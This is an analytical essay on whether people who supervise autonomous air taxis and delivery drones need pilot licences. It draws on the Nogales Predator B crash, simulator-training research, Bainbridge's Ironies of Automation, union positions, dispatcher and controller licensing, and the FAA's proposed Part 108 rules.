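He had little preparation for this aircraft. Only five of the 27 hours were training, and no Predator B simulator was available. He had skipped five training events, two of them on handing over control. Border Protection had approved him only on condition that an instructor was in the control station with him, but that night the instructor was in a building across the ramp.

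The control station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the agent who ran the camera. Each had a lever whose function depended on which console controlled the aircraft. The lever's middle position shut off the engine's fuel on the pilot's console but locked the camera's iris on the camera console, where operators usually left it in that position. Before moving control from one console to the other, the pilot was supposed to follow a checklist and set the levers to match.

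After the pilot took over for his second turn, the data on his console froze. He phoned the instructor, then switched control to the camera console without using the checklist or matching the levers. He later said he had been in a hurry. The fuel valve closed and the engine stopped.

An engine-out warning appeared four seconds after the switch, among several others on a lower display. Every alarm had the same tone, and a technician who heard this one thought the satellite link had dropped. The pilot saw the aircraft losing height but did not know why. The technician recalled him saying the second console had frozen too. They cut the data link so that the aircraft would start its lost-link routine of climbing to 15,000 feet and following a preset course. Without an engine it could only descend, and hills or the horizon soon blocked its radio signal. The instructor arrived and saw that the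 console's controls were in the wrong position, but he could not regain contact.

| | Frozen console | Stopped engine |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Correct | Missed |
| Choice | Reasonable: switch consoles | Wrong: cut the link |
| Execution | Wrong: no checklist, levers not matched | Carried out as intended |

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. He had about two minutes between the switch and the loss of all data from the aircraft. He thought a second console had frozen, and cutting the link would have been a sensible response to that.

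Cockpit experience may have helped him notice the loss of height. But he could not have learned from it what the lever did, nor from his time on the Predator A, whose console had no such lever. Some of his other mistakes involved things pilots do learn, such as using checklists, and he was qualified to teach others. Instrument pilots also learn to keep controllers informed in an emergency. He reported the lost link but did not tell them that the aircraft had sunk below its protected airspace, and neither he nor the controllers declared an emergency.

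One accident can't prove that cockpit experience is useless, because nobody knows how a non-pilot would have handled the same failure. The NTSB also criticised the station's design, its maintenance and Border Protection's oversight. The station's log listed 16 lockups since the previous December, including two shortly before this flight took off. Lockups were routine by then, and this one became an emergency only because of what the pilot did next.

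The board made 17 recommendations to Border Protection, and none was for more hours in crewed aircraft. The board recommended clearer warnings, proof that pilots could carry out emergency procedures, and a backup pilot or someone equally capable nearby. It also recommended training in what the aircraft does after losing its link, because it had found that pilots did not know the path the aircraft would first take. An air-taxi supervisor would need the same kind of knowledge, and would not get it by earning a private licence.

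Another crew had recovered from almost the same mistake. In July 2004, a Coast Guard Altair, a very similar aircraft, lost fuel to its engine after the crew switched operating positions, but they restarted the engine. Aviation knowledge may have helped them, or they may have known the console better. The NTSB mentions the incident in a footnote and does not credit cockpit experience for the recovery.

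Slips at the console caused other losses. The U.S. Air Force's *Predator accident report released* describes an August 2006 training flight on which a contractor trying to retract the landing gear pressed the wrong switch and shut off the engine. Extensive experience in another aircraft would not have taught him where that switch was.

### Practising failures on the supervisor's own system

An employer could instead have supervisors practise failures on a simulator of their own aircraft and station. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each supervisor has one two-hour session a month with four failures. They would face 48 failures a year, as many as they would meet on the job in about 107 years at the rate assumed earlier. Twenty sessions would take 40 hours, the usual minimum for a private licence.

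The Nogales accident suggests that simulator practice could help, because an exercise in switching consoles would have rehearsed the step the pilot got wrong. The simulator would only have needed to show a frozen screen, not recreate the fault behind it, which engineers failed to reproduce in two days of tests. It is less certain that practice would have stopped a hurried pilot from skipping the checklist.

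How well pilots handle a rare failure depends a lot on how their training sessions are run. In one simulator experiment, 20 airline pilots spent about half an hour practising engine and rudder failures on a light twin-engined aeroplane that most did not know well. Half knew what would fail and repeated the same exercises, while the other half got the failures in a varied order, with little warning. All 20 then faced an emergency that combined the failures in a new way. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice.

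The less successful group averaged about 7,600 flight hours, but that experience did not make up for half an hour of the wrong kind of practice. The test came soon after the training, so it could not show how long the benefit of varied practice would last. Varied practice also gave no clear advantage when the pilots faced an unrelated fault, an airspeed indicator that read too low. An employer would therefore have to cover many kinds of failure in training.

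Designers can put into a simulator only the failures they have thought of. The best argument for a flying background is probably that someone who understands weather, energy and airspace may be able to reason through a problem nobody rehearsed. This is plausible, particularly for choosing where to land. But a supervisor could learn much of this knowledge in a classroom, and experienced 747 pilots had trouble even with rehearsed emergencies when the details changed.

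A randomised trial could compare flying hours with simulator hours, provided that the researchers tested both groups on failures neither had practised. They should also wait several months before testing, since a supervisor may go years before the first real failure.

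## Does autonomy make airmanship unnecessary?

Companies that build self-flying aircraft have an argument that does not depend on the result of any such trial. If software does the flying, it hardly matters whether flying lessons make people better at it. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. The aircraft performs every time-critical task.
2. The supervisor cannot steer.
3. An employer can teach all the remaining tasks directly, without an aeroplane.

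A pilot licence therefore tests the wrong things.

In an interview for Roland Berger's *Urban Air Mobility* (2021), Gary Gysin, then Wisk's chief executive, called the supervisor's job "a role more akin to ATC [air traffic control] than a traditional pilot". Wisk also presents its supervisor as the next stage in the process by which computers replaced navigators and flight engineers on airliners. The company estimates that computers already perform about 93 percent of the functions on an airliner.

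Wisk also argues that a pilot's medical standard would exclude wheelchair users who could do the job. That is a good reason to write a different medical standard for a desk job, but it has no bearing on training. A state can set medical and training requirements separately, as the US Air Force did with its waivers for grounded Predator pilots.

Neither Gysin nor Wisk goes as far as saying that autonomy makes airmanship unnecessary. Wisk accepts that not just anyone could be a supervisor, and it plans to suggest requirements to the FAA, which will make the final decision. David Oord, a policy manager at the company, told NBAA, a trade association for business aviation, that automating routine work would free the supervisor for "high-level aeronautical decision-making". Such decision-making is a large part of airmanship, so Wisk is really claiming only that hand-flying is unnecessary, which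 is much easier to defend.

### Does the aircraft do everything urgent?

Other companies claim their software can do more. Jon Hanlon of Zipline, which delivers medical supplies by drone, told NBAA that the aircraft "handles all exceptions by itself, with defined contingencies and responses". A monitoring pilot steps in only for things beyond the individual aircraft, such as a change in the weather. Robert Rose, chief executive of Reliable Robotics, which is automating cargo aeroplanes, described a system that rejects any flight plan leading into terrain.

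Software can have a defined response only to exceptions that somebody foresaw. Wisk, more cautious than Hanlon, designs its aircraft to respond to "most events" and gives the supervisor a command for an immediate precautionary landing. A supervisor would need that command mainly when the aircraft had not dealt with something urgent, so the first premise is not quite true even of Wisk's plan.

Wisk's 93 percent figure does not show that autonomy makes airmanship unnecessary. Wisk does not explain how it counted, and a count gives the same weight to holding an altitude as to choosing where to land with a failing battery. The argument also depends on aircraft that companies still have to prove. Rose said that a prototype might fail once in 100 missions, whereas a certified system could fail only once in 100 million hours. A regulator should not relax the requirements for supervisors based on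 the second figure until a company has shown that it can meet that figure.

But if the first premise is false, the remedy is to fix the aircraft, and it does not follow that the supervisor should be a pilot. The radio link can drop at any moment, so an aircraft that needs a person's help within seconds is unsafe even if that person is a pilot.

### What is left when nobody steers

The second premise is true of Wisk's system, and pilots' unions concede part of what follows from it. In *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2015), the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), which represents airline pilots in the United States and Canada, called physical control of the aircraft a basic skill that every pilot must master. But it considered other things "far more important", including knowledge of weather, airspace limits and air traffic control, and the ability to analyse risks and anticipate trouble.

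ALPA was writing about aircraft that a remote pilot controls. It left out autonomous aircraft because it did not expect them to share airspace with other traffic soon. Its list still fits the supervisor's job well, perhaps better than it fits the job of landing a Predator by hand.

ALPA concluded from that list that pilots on the ground should have the same training, proficiency and experience as all other pilots. The list alone doesn't establish this, because everything on it is knowledge or judgement, and ALPA would still have to show that people need to fly to acquire it.

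ALPA also argued that a remote pilot can react only to a malfunction the system explicitly announces, whereas a pilot on board may see, feel, smell or hear trouble coming. This is somewhat overstated, because a few participants in Williams's FAA experiment noticed the heading drifting before the warning. It is also a poor argument for putting a pilot at the desk, since a pilot there cannot smell smoke from the aircraft either. ALPA itself said that the lost margin of safety "must be replaced by other means", which suggests better sensors.

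### Bainbridge and the leftover tasks

The third premise assumes that an employer can list the supervisor's remaining tasks and teach them. The classic objection is in Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied people who ran industrial plants and took some of her examples from the flight deck.

Bainbridge observed that designers often regard human operators as unreliable and try to eliminate them, but still leave them the tasks that the designers cannot think how to automate. The result may be an arbitrary collection of jobs with little support for doing them. Automating the easy parts of the work can make the remaining parts harder, because the operator no longer gets practice from the easy ones.

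She also doubted that instruction alone could prepare people for this. Operators can invent a response to an unusual situation only if they understand the process well, and Bainbridge held that this understanding develops through use and feedback on the results. People who learn the theory in a classroom, without practical exercises, will probably not understand much of it or remember it when they need it. She cited a worry that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of monitors who had once run them by hand. The next generation would not have those skills. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) concludes that monitors cannot be unskilled, because they would not know what to look for.

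This supports the case for cockpit experience less than it seems to, because pilots are not closely comparable to Bainbridge's former manual operators, who had controlled the same plant that they later monitored. No supervisor will ever have flown Wisk's air taxi by hand, since it has no controls for doing so. Someone who has flown a petrol-engined light aeroplane is more like an operator from a different plant.

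Flying a conventional aircraft and supervising an autonomous one have some things in common, chiefly weather, airspace and air traffic control. A student pilot who underestimates a headwind sees the fuel gauge fall faster than planned, which is the kind of feedback Bainbridge thought necessary. Her argument therefore gives some support to flying experience for these subjects, but for failing battery cells, wrong energy forecasts and lost links, it supports only practice on the supervisor's own system.

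As remedies, Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, where that was unrealistic, giving them simulator practice. Only simulator practice is possible with Wisk's aircraft. A primitive simulator can teach a system's basic behavior, but people need one that shows changes over time to learn to diagnose gradual faults. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

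Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" ends by suggesting that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training that person. This contradicts the simple argument that better software means the supervisor needs to know less. But it supports a long and demanding course, and 40 hours in a light aeroplane would be a poor way to provide one.

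Bainbridge raised one problem that neither a licence nor a course would solve, which is that operators need time to understand what a system is doing. Plant operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. An air-taxi flight lasts half an hour or less. If a colleague hands over two flights to deal with an emergency, the supervisor who takes them may have only just built up a full picture when the aircraft land. An air taxi is simpler to follow than a chemical plant, so a few minutes might be enough, but the example suggests that companies should test handovers as carefully as routine supervision.

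Regulators may also misread an early safety record. Suppose the first air-taxi companies hire former pilots as supervisors, have few accidents and then ask to recruit people who have never flown. Their record would show how well the system works when pilots supervise it, and skills that the new recruits lack might have helped prevent accidents. To find out whether flying experience mattered, companies would need to record each supervisor's background from the start.

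### What pilots' associations want

In *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) wanted every uncrewed aircraft to have a responsible person in command at all times, with suitable training and an "independent safety mandate". It also wanted commercial operators to be commercially licensed and to have a medical certificate and, when necessary, an instrument rating. Newbery, president of Hong Kong's airline pilots' association, forwarded the paper to the city's legislators in *Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017).

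That could mean an ordinary commercial pilot licence or an equivalent one for remote pilots. IFALPA also asked regulators to establish which skills people need to pilot an aircraft remotely, which suggests it had not already decided that cockpit experience was essential. In *Remote Pilots* (2019), IFALPA welcomed the remote pilot licence that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, had created for international flights under instrument rules. It expected holders to meet the same standards of airmanship as other pilots. In January, IFALPA (2026) still listed both papers and recorded no specific policy on qualifications and training for future air traffic operations.

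ALPA has been stricter, though its requests have also varied. When the FAA announced its small-drone rules in June 2016, ALPA (2016) wanted commercial drone pilots to hold the same certificate as commercial pilots. That August, ALPA (2016) asked for a written test and a flight test before anyone received a commercial certificate for small drones, which is closer to a demanding remote pilot licence. ICAO's *Training and Education General Recommendations* suggests online training for the lowest risks and a practical test for higher ones, possibly with experience in crewed aircraft as well.

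Some of IFALPA's objections are to the aircraft rather than its supervisor. In 2017 it did not believe that uncrewed aircraft could carry out air transport as safely as crewed ones, because a person on the ground would struggle to understand a complicated emergency. If that is right, requiring the supervisor to hold a pilot licence would not make an uncrewed air taxi acceptable. In *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), IFALPA and European pilots' unions insist that humans keep full control in all operations. Wisk's supervisor has no stick and may lose the link to the aircraft, so no qualification would allow them to meet that condition.

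The 2017 paper also opposed autonomous aircraft in shared airspace, on the grounds that aviation rules assume a pilot in command who can break a rule when safety requires it. It used ICAO's definition, under which an autonomous aircraft allows no intervention in the management of the flight. Wisk's air taxi is probably a remotely piloted aircraft by that definition, because its supervisor can change the route. IFALPA's other conditions would then apply, including a limit of one aircraft per remote pilot. For small commercial drones, IFALPA's *Safe Small Commercial Unmanned Aircraft Operating Rules* accepts exceptions that a regulator has authorised.

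The industry's best answer is the method Hanlon described to NBAA, in which a company takes each existing requirement for a crewed aircraft and shows whether the system or the remote pilot fulfils it. If a company did this honestly for every task a pilot performs, the tasks left over would form a syllabus for the supervisor, and regulators could see which of them a pilot licence already tests. Oord accepted that the industry has to prove its case with data. Rose's other argument, that autonomous flight will happen elsewhere if it doesn't happen in the United States, is about competition and has no bearing on who should supervise it.

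### What each side stands to gain

Pilots' associations have members to protect. In a 2019 leaflet, IFALPA encouraged national associations to recruit remote pilots, partly to prevent companies from playing them off against airline pilots, and considered it reasonable to raise remote pilots' wages towards airline levels. A licence that takes years to earn would help raise those wages, because it limits how many people can compete for the work.

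Companies have the opposite interest. Gysin linked autonomy to lower costs and mass adoption, and Rose said small aircraft on regional routes would not be economically viable without it. Zipline told NBAA that one pilot monitored up to six aircraft in the United States and that one person might oversee more than 20 abroad. ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, called plans for airliners with one pilot, and eventually none, a "profit-over-safety scheme", according to FLYING's *Global Transport Workers Push Back Against Single-Pilot Operations*.

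To estimate roughly where most of the money is, suppose, using invented figures, that each year a supervisor costs a company $120,000, or $180,000 with a pilot licence, and works 1,500 hours with a full load of half-hour flights.

| Supervisor | Cost per flight, one aircraft at a time | Cost per flight, three aircraft at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Without a pilot licence | $40 | $13 |
| With a pilot licence | $60 | $20 |

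If each supervisor oversees three aircraft, requiring a licence adds about $7 to the cost of each flight. IFALPA's limit of one aircraft per supervisor would add about $27, even if the supervisor had no licence. A strict limit on aircraft per supervisor would therefore cost the industry more than a strict licence requirement, unless there are too few pilots to hire. A company might accept a licence requirement in return for permission to assign each supervisor more aircraft, which would reduce safety if workload matters more than background.

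Both sides' interests are reasons to check their evidence, but they do not make either side wrong.

### A person who can refuse

IFALPA's "independent safety mandate" raises a separate question of accountability, which is whether the supervisor answers to anyone besides the employer. The dispute so far has been about whether the supervisor is competent to do the job.

A manager with passengers waiting might tell a supervisor to accept a flight plan with a thin battery reserve. Boeing's scheme gives the supervisor the right to reject the plan. But if the company wrote that rule and also trained, approved and pays the supervisor, it can penalise them for refusing. Supervisors who hold a licence can reply that the state might suspend it if they accept the plan. They can also take the licence to another employer, so they risk less by refusing. Licensing also lets the state stop a reckless supervisor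 from moving to a competitor and repeating the behaviour there.

Without personal licences, the state could still suspend the company's authority to operate. That threat would give managers a strong reason to take care, but a suspension would ground the whole fleet, so a regulator may hesitate to impose one over one person's conduct. In *Clear Words, Safer Skies*, Duquette, a former licensed dispatcher, calls for more accountability for people who make operational decisions under Part 108.

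These benefits depend on the licence being personal, issued by the state and required for the work, not on the holder having flown an aeroplane. The accountability argument therefore supports some personal licence, but not specifically a pilot licence. A supervisor's licence might provide better accountability, because the state could judge supervisors against standards written for supervision.

A licence is also weak evidence of competence if the training behind it is poor. Operators at a workshop described in *Issue*, from Australia's aviation regulator, CASA, worried about the abilities of some licensed remote pilots who applied to them for jobs. They said some schools let students pass without making sure they understood everything.

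Holding supervisors accountable can also be unfair. Boeing would keep the supervisor responsible for an aircraft even after its link had failed. Suspending supervisors for what happened while the link was down would punish them for something they could do almost nothing about, and might draw attention away from the designers. Any licensing rule would have to specify which decisions the supervisor is accountable for.

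### Flight dispatchers

The United States already licenses people for safety-critical aviation work on the ground. Airline dispatchers plan flights, follow their progress and share responsibility for them with the captain. Federal regulations on eCFR require each dispatcher to hold a personal certificate and show it to inspectors on request.

The eligibility rule, also on eCFR, requires applicants to be at least 23 and to pass a knowledge test and a practical test, but not to hold a pilot licence or a medical certificate. The subjects in *Knowledge requirements* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) include meteorology, human factors, aeronautical decision making, crew resource management and the rules that apply to airline transport pilots, who hold the highest grade of pilot licence. In the practical test, applicants apply this knowledge to a large airliner, from preflight planning through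 every phase of flight, including abnormal situations.

Candidates can qualify through earlier experience, such as work as an air traffic controller, or by completing an approved course. DroneXL (2025) reported that Pilot Institute, a drone training company, put the course at 200 hours and complained that Part 108's flight coordinators would need nothing comparable. That is five times the minimum flying time for a private licence.

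Dispatchers are the best practical support for the claim that people can learn aviation judgement without flying. The FAA thinks it can test their decision-making on the ground, and it lets them share responsibility for passenger airliners.

But dispatchers share that responsibility with a captain, who sees the weather ahead and can reject a bad plan. Nobody on board Wisk's air taxi could do either. Wisk's fleet manager, who plans the flights, also resembles a dispatcher more than the supervisor does. The supervisor's job resembles the non-flying part of a captain's job.

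### Air traffic controllers

Gysin chose controllers, who do not have to be pilots, as the comparison. According to the FAA's *CTO Specific FAQs*, tower controllers outside federal employment need a control tower operator certificate. The agency's own controllers also needed one until 2015, when the FAA dropped the requirement as redundant because they already held another personal document, the FAA Credential.

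An old FAA manual lists traffic control procedures, radio frequencies, navigation aids and weather observation among the subjects of the tower operator's written test. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Required credentials, certificates, and ratings or qualifications* also requires a controller to hold a rating for the particular tower or work under the supervision of someone who does. Certificate holders must normally also have worked at that tower for at least three of the preceding six months.

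This would be a good model for supervisors. A regulator could issue a general supervisor's licence and add a rating for each aircraft type, control station and set of routes. The ratings would lapse without recent practice. Such a rule would have addressed the Nogales pilot's lack of preparation more directly than another certificate for crewed flying.

| | Dispatcher | Tower controller | Wisk's planned supervisor |
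|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Planning and following flights | Separating aircraft and issuing clearances | Approving plans and overseeing up to three flights |
| Personal credential | Required | Required | Undecided |
| Pilot licence | Not required | Not required | Undecided |
| Pilot on board who can question a decision | Yes | Yes | No |

Gysin's comparison works for the supervisor's commands, since controllers also give headings and altitudes to several aircraft that they cannot steer. It fails on responsibility, because a controller does not decide whether an aircraft has enough battery to reach its destination, and a pilot can refuse an unsafe instruction. Wisk's supervisor would decide whether the battery is sufficient, and only software on board could check that decision. Software such as Rose's can reject a route into a hillside, but it cannot detect a mistake that its designers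 did not program it to recognise.

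## What licence do the rules ask of people who supervise delivery drones?

In the United States, people who supervise delivery drones have generally needed a commercial pilot licence, because the law treats a company that delivers parcels out of sight as an air carrier. Under the FAA's proposed Part 108, they would need no personal licence. The FAA based the licence requirement mainly on the wording of older laws, and it based the proposal on an argument about automation and corporate responsibility. Neither is based on an experiment that compared pilots with non-pilots.

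### Why early operators needed a pilot licence

Before 2016, a company could fly a drone for business with an experimental or restricted approval for the aircraft, or with an exemption under Section 333 of a 2012 law. In each case, the pilot needed a certificate under Part 61, the FAA's rules for pilots of crewed aircraft, according to a table published by the Flight Safety Foundation.

A company called Clayco asked the FAA to let it operate without a licensed pilot. The FAA refused, in a decision quoted in the forum thread *More FAA Commercial Exemptions Granted*. Section 333 let the agency waive aircraft certification, but not the statute that requires an airman certificate, the legal term for a personal aviation licence. The FAA's exemptions from this period also cited the government security screening that licensed pilots had already passed, so neither reason for requiring a licence concerned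 skill.

The FAA did consider skill when choosing which licence to require. When it exempted several film companies in 2014, it accepted a private licence instead of a commercial one, reasoning that a commercial pilot's extra experience in crewed aircraft would not match the skills needed to fly a small camera drone. By 2015 it also accepted a sport pilot certificate, which can take as few as 20 flight hours. The agency was evidently looking for the least cockpit experience that would still satisfy the statute.

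### Part 107 and the knowledge test

In Part 107, the small-drone rule published in the Federal Register (2016), the FAA created a new airman certificate, the remote pilot certificate, which satisfied the statute without requiring anyone to fly an aeroplane. Applicants take a knowledge test but no flight test. The rule covers drones under 55 pounds that normally stay within the operator's sight. The FAA argued that a light drone close to its operator poses little danger and that the operator can bring it down quickly if something goes wrong.

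Not everyone at the controls has to pass even the knowledge test. The rule's text, reproduced by Rupprecht Law, allows an uncertificated person to fly if a certificated remote pilot supervises them directly and can take control immediately. That exception suits a beginner standing next to an instructor, but it would be of little use to a delivery company whose aircraft have no manual controls to take over.

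Under Part 107, licensed pilots who have completed a flight review in the past 24 months can take an online course instead of the knowledge test, as Rupprecht Law explains. The FAA therefore thinks a pilot already knows much of what the test covers, such as airspace and weather. But the test is all that pilots get to skip, and a person who has never flown gets the same certificate by passing it.

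### Delivery companies as air carriers

A company can deliver packages for pay under Part 107 only if the drone stays in sight, which rules out most useful deliveries. The FAA can waive the sight rule for a company that inspects power lines, but not for one that carries other people's property for pay. Delivery companies have therefore had to qualify as air carriers under Part 135, the rules written for charter and commuter airlines.

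The FAA has said in guidance that the remote pilot in command of a Part 135 flight needs a commercial pilot certificate. It has exempted delivery companies from other requirements that make no sense without a cockpit, such as keeping registration papers in the aircraft.

The commercial licence is hard to justify on grounds of risk. A drone inspecting a roof poses much the same danger to the people below as a similar drone delivering lunch to the same street. Yet the inspection company's remote pilot needs to have passed a knowledge test, while the delivery company's needs hundreds of hours in a cockpit, because somebody is paying for the delivery. Strict rules for air carriers make sense when they carry passengers, whose lives need more protection than a parcel does.

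### What the FAA proposed in 2025

Part 108 would replace both arrangements for flights beyond visual line of sight. According to DroneXL's (2025) walk-through of the proposal, the FAA would stop granting Part 107 waivers for such flights and would remove paid delivery from Part 107 altogether.

The proposal was not yet law on 3 December 2026. It had been under White House review since 10 July, as Ryan reported. Congress had given the FAA until 7 December, 16 months after the proposal was published, to issue the final rule. The agency had missed its September 2024 deadline for the proposal. The personnel rules described here are therefore those proposed in August 2025, and the final rule may differ.

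Part 108 would cover aircraft that weigh up to 1,320 pounds, including their load, and fly no higher than 400 feet, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* (BVLOS means beyond visual line of sight). Delivery drones would have lower weight limits, which Pilot Institute gives as 55 pounds for a company with a permit and 110 pounds for one with an operating certificate. A company with a permit could have up to 100 aircraft, while a certificate would involve closer scrutiny by the FAA. The heaviest aircraft would mostly do farm work and surveys.

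#### The operations supervisor

Each company would have to appoint an operations supervisor. The FAA's preamble describes this person as "directly responsible for and the final authority" on the safety of all the company's aircraft. The supervisor could qualify through training, experience or expertise, and the company would decide whether they had enough.

Boeing's plan for air taxis makes the person watching a flight responsible for it, but Part 108 would give final authority to a manager who might not be watching any flight. At a company with a permit, that manager could be responsible for 100 drones at once. Giving the manager final authority is reasonable for decisions about training and procedures, but it leaves unclear how much authority a flight coordinator would have to refuse an unsafe launch.

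#### The flight coordinator

The FAA would let flight coordinators change speed, altitude or heading with buttons or a touchscreen, which it calls simplified user interaction, but would prohibit sticks, pedals, throttles and hand controllers. A flight coordinator would therefore be a remote supervisor with nearly the same commands as Boeing's.

Published summaries disagree about whether every company would need a coordinator. The FAA and NAAA, the American association for agricultural aviation, both describe the coordinator as one of two required positions. But Crowell & Moring, a law firm, writes that companies would appoint coordinators "as needed", and DroneXL says the need would depend on the manufacturer's operating instructions. DroneXL's account is the most specific and probably the most reliable. If it is right, the FAA could accept an aircraft that flies with nobody watching it,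 and there would be no supervisor to license.

The manufacturer would also specify how many aircraft one coordinator may watch, and the FAA would evaluate each company's plan to fly several at once. Some of the best-known delivery companies, including Zipline, design their own drones, so they would be proposing the limit on their own employees' workload. A higher limit would save them money. The FAA's evaluation would be the main check on that limit, so the quality of the evaluation could matter more than any rule about the coordinator's background.

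#### Five hours of experience

A coordinator would need at least five hours of experience operating the same make and model of drone within the past 12 months. The operations supervisor, another coordinator, or someone else the company considers qualified would oversee those hours. Pilot Institute describes five hours as both the entry requirement and the amount needed each year to stay current.

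Requiring recent experience on the same model is sensible, as the Nogales crash showed. But five hours of routine deliveries would teach a coordinator almost nothing about failures. At the invented rate used earlier, one necessary intervention in 10,000 aircraft-hours, a trainee watching one drone for five hours would have a 0.05 percent chance of seeing an intervention. With 20 drones, the chance would be about 1 percent. Five hours in a simulator with a failure every 15 minutes would give the trainee 20 failures to practise on. The FAA could therefore improve the requirement a great deal by specifying what happens during the hours rather than increasing their number.

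#### Training, rest and security

The company would have to ensure its staff were suitably trained in a list of topics that largely matches the Part 107 syllabus. Holders of the remote pilot certificate would get no automatic credit, although the company could choose to give some. The FAA would require companies with an operating certificate to develop a formal training programme and a safety management system (a set of procedures for finding and reducing risks). Companies with permits would generally have more freedom.

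No position would require an FAA medical certificate. Staff could work up to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, with ten consecutive hours of rest before a shift and one day off a week. Each company would have to decide how often its coordinators took a break. In the complacency experiments described earlier, people missed failures within a single session, so 14 hours is a long shift for someone watching a screen on which almost nothing goes wrong.

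The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) would vet supervisors and coordinators. It might check terrorist watchlists, immigration status and, using fingerprints, criminal records. The FAA originally had two reasons for requiring a pilot licence, and one was to obtain this kind of screening. Part 108 would remove that reason by providing the screening directly.

But a security check doesn't replace the licence as a means of discipline. If a company dismissed a coordinator for habitually ignoring battery warnings, another company could hire them and sign off five supervised hours on a different drone.

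The record-keeping rules would provide some of the data researchers need to compare coordinators who are pilots with those who are not. Companies would have to record which staff they assigned to each flight, and report to the FAA the hours flown by each drone, any unplanned landings, losses of control or communication, and damage above $500. With those figures the FAA could calculate accidents per flight hour, which Williams could not do for military drones. But the FAA's summary of the required records does not list the coordinators' flying background, which researchers would also need for the comparison.

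### Why the FAA would drop the certificate

In its preamble, as quoted by DroneXL, the FAA argues that certification "is not consistent with the envisioned UAS and operation". The agency says that the pilot of a crewed aircraft ensures safety from the flight deck, but that as uncrewed aircraft become more autonomous, "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease" and the industry relies on technology instead. The FAA therefore proposes to shift some responsibilities "from individuals to organizations", which would have to ensure that their employees are competent.

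This is a good reason to stop requiring a commercial pilot licence. The argument is stronger for delivery drones than for air taxis, because a coordinator will seldom need clearances and instrument procedures below 400 feet, and these are the most transferable part of a pilot's training. A delivery drone also has nobody on board and weighs at most 110 pounds.

Automated flight is a weaker reason to have no exam at all. The FAA explains that Part 107 needs a knowledge test because many people who fly under it are hobbyists and other individuals who may not know the rules. It also acknowledges that Part 107 drones "rely heavily on user input and hand flying", a skill the test does not measure. Part 108 would remove the hand-flying and drop the test, even though the coordinator's remaining work would be mostly knowledge and judgement, which a written test can measure at least in part.

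The FAA answers that a company will train its own people and lose its authorisation if it does so badly. That works only where there is a company, and Part 108 also includes a permit for recreational flights, with one drone of up to 55 pounds travelling as far as ten nautical miles from the flight coordinator. According to Pilot Institute, these flyers would need neither an operations supervisor nor the five hours of experience. The FAA included a test in Part 107 because of hobbyists, yet under Part 108 they could fly much farther without the certificate or a company responsible for training them, although the drone's automation would reduce the danger.

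The case for dropping the pilot certificate also depends on the aircraft being as reliable as the FAA expects. Part 108 would not require the traditional airworthiness certificate. Instead, the manufacturer would test the drone against standards agreed within the industry and declare that it complied, and the FAA would decide whether to accept the declaration. This costs much less than full certification and may well be adequate for small drones. But the FAA would stop examining the supervisor because it trusts the drone, while also examining the drone less closely than usual.

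The proposal also raises a legal question, because the FAA told Clayco in 2014 that it could not waive the airman certificate. In 2018, Congress allowed the government to decide whether flying certain uncrewed aircraft requires one, so the FAA is no longer bound to require it for those aircraft.

### What the 2022 committee recommended

The FAA had received different advice from a committee of drone companies, pilots' groups and others, which it set up in 2021 to recommend rules for flights beyond visual line of sight. The committee's March 2022 report recommended keeping the remote pilot certificate and adding a rating for these flights, which applicants would earn by passing a test on the extra subjects. Companies would provide practical training on their own systems. The committee did not think remote pilots needed experience in crewed aircraft.

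When the FAA published *UAS Beyond Visual Line-of-Sight Operations*, a request for comment, it was still reviewing the recommendations and asking for technical advice on ideas it might use in exemptions. When it later proposed Part 108, it kept the company training but dropped the personal certificate.

| Arrangement | Personal licence | Cockpit experience | Who judges the individual |
|---|---|---|---|
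| Section 333 exemptions | Pilot licence | Yes; as little as 20 hours by 2015 | FAA or its examiners |
| Part 107 | Remote pilot certificate | No | FAA, by knowledge test |
| Delivery under Part 135 | Commercial pilot licence | Yes; normally 250 hours in aeroplanes | FAA or its examiners, and the company |
| 2022 committee | Remote pilot certificate with an added rating | No | FAA by knowledge test; company for practical skill |
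| Part 108 as proposed | None | No | The company |

The committee's version would require a coordinator to study and pay an exam fee. The FAA would then know that everyone in the job had learned the same minimum, and it could still suspend an individual's certificate. Since the rule would already require fingerprints and a background check for each person, a written test would not add much delay. The FAA's reasoning about automation explains why coordinators do not need to be pilots, but it does little to explain why they do not need to pass a written test either.

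### Objections to the personnel rules

The FAA (2025) received 1,025,014 comments on the whole proposal, though some may have come from organised campaigns. Drone companies and crewed-aircraft pilots both criticised the personnel rules, for different reasons.

DLA Piper (2025), a law firm that summarised the comments, reports that industry groups and many operators warned that the proposal would effectively rule out traditional control by a pilot. Drone U's *Part 108*, a set of suggested comments from a drone training company, recommended that companies keep a manual override for when the automation malfunctions. It also supported authorising companies instead of certificating each pilot.

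Those two requests are hard to combine. An override is useful only if the supervisor can fly by hand in bad conditions and after months without practice. A company that wants one should expect the FAA to test its staff's flying, which Part 108 avoids by removing manual control. An override may be justified on a drone that stays close to its operator, but for a distant one, an automatic landing or return is likely to be safer.

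DroneUp, a delivery company, opposed removing the remote pilot. It argued that "Flight Coordinator" is an ambiguous title that lacks the rigour of established positions, such as chief pilot, that have made people accountable for decades. A title alone doesn't make anyone safer, but the complaint about accountability is fair, because a flight coordinator, unlike a chief pilot, would have no licence to lose.

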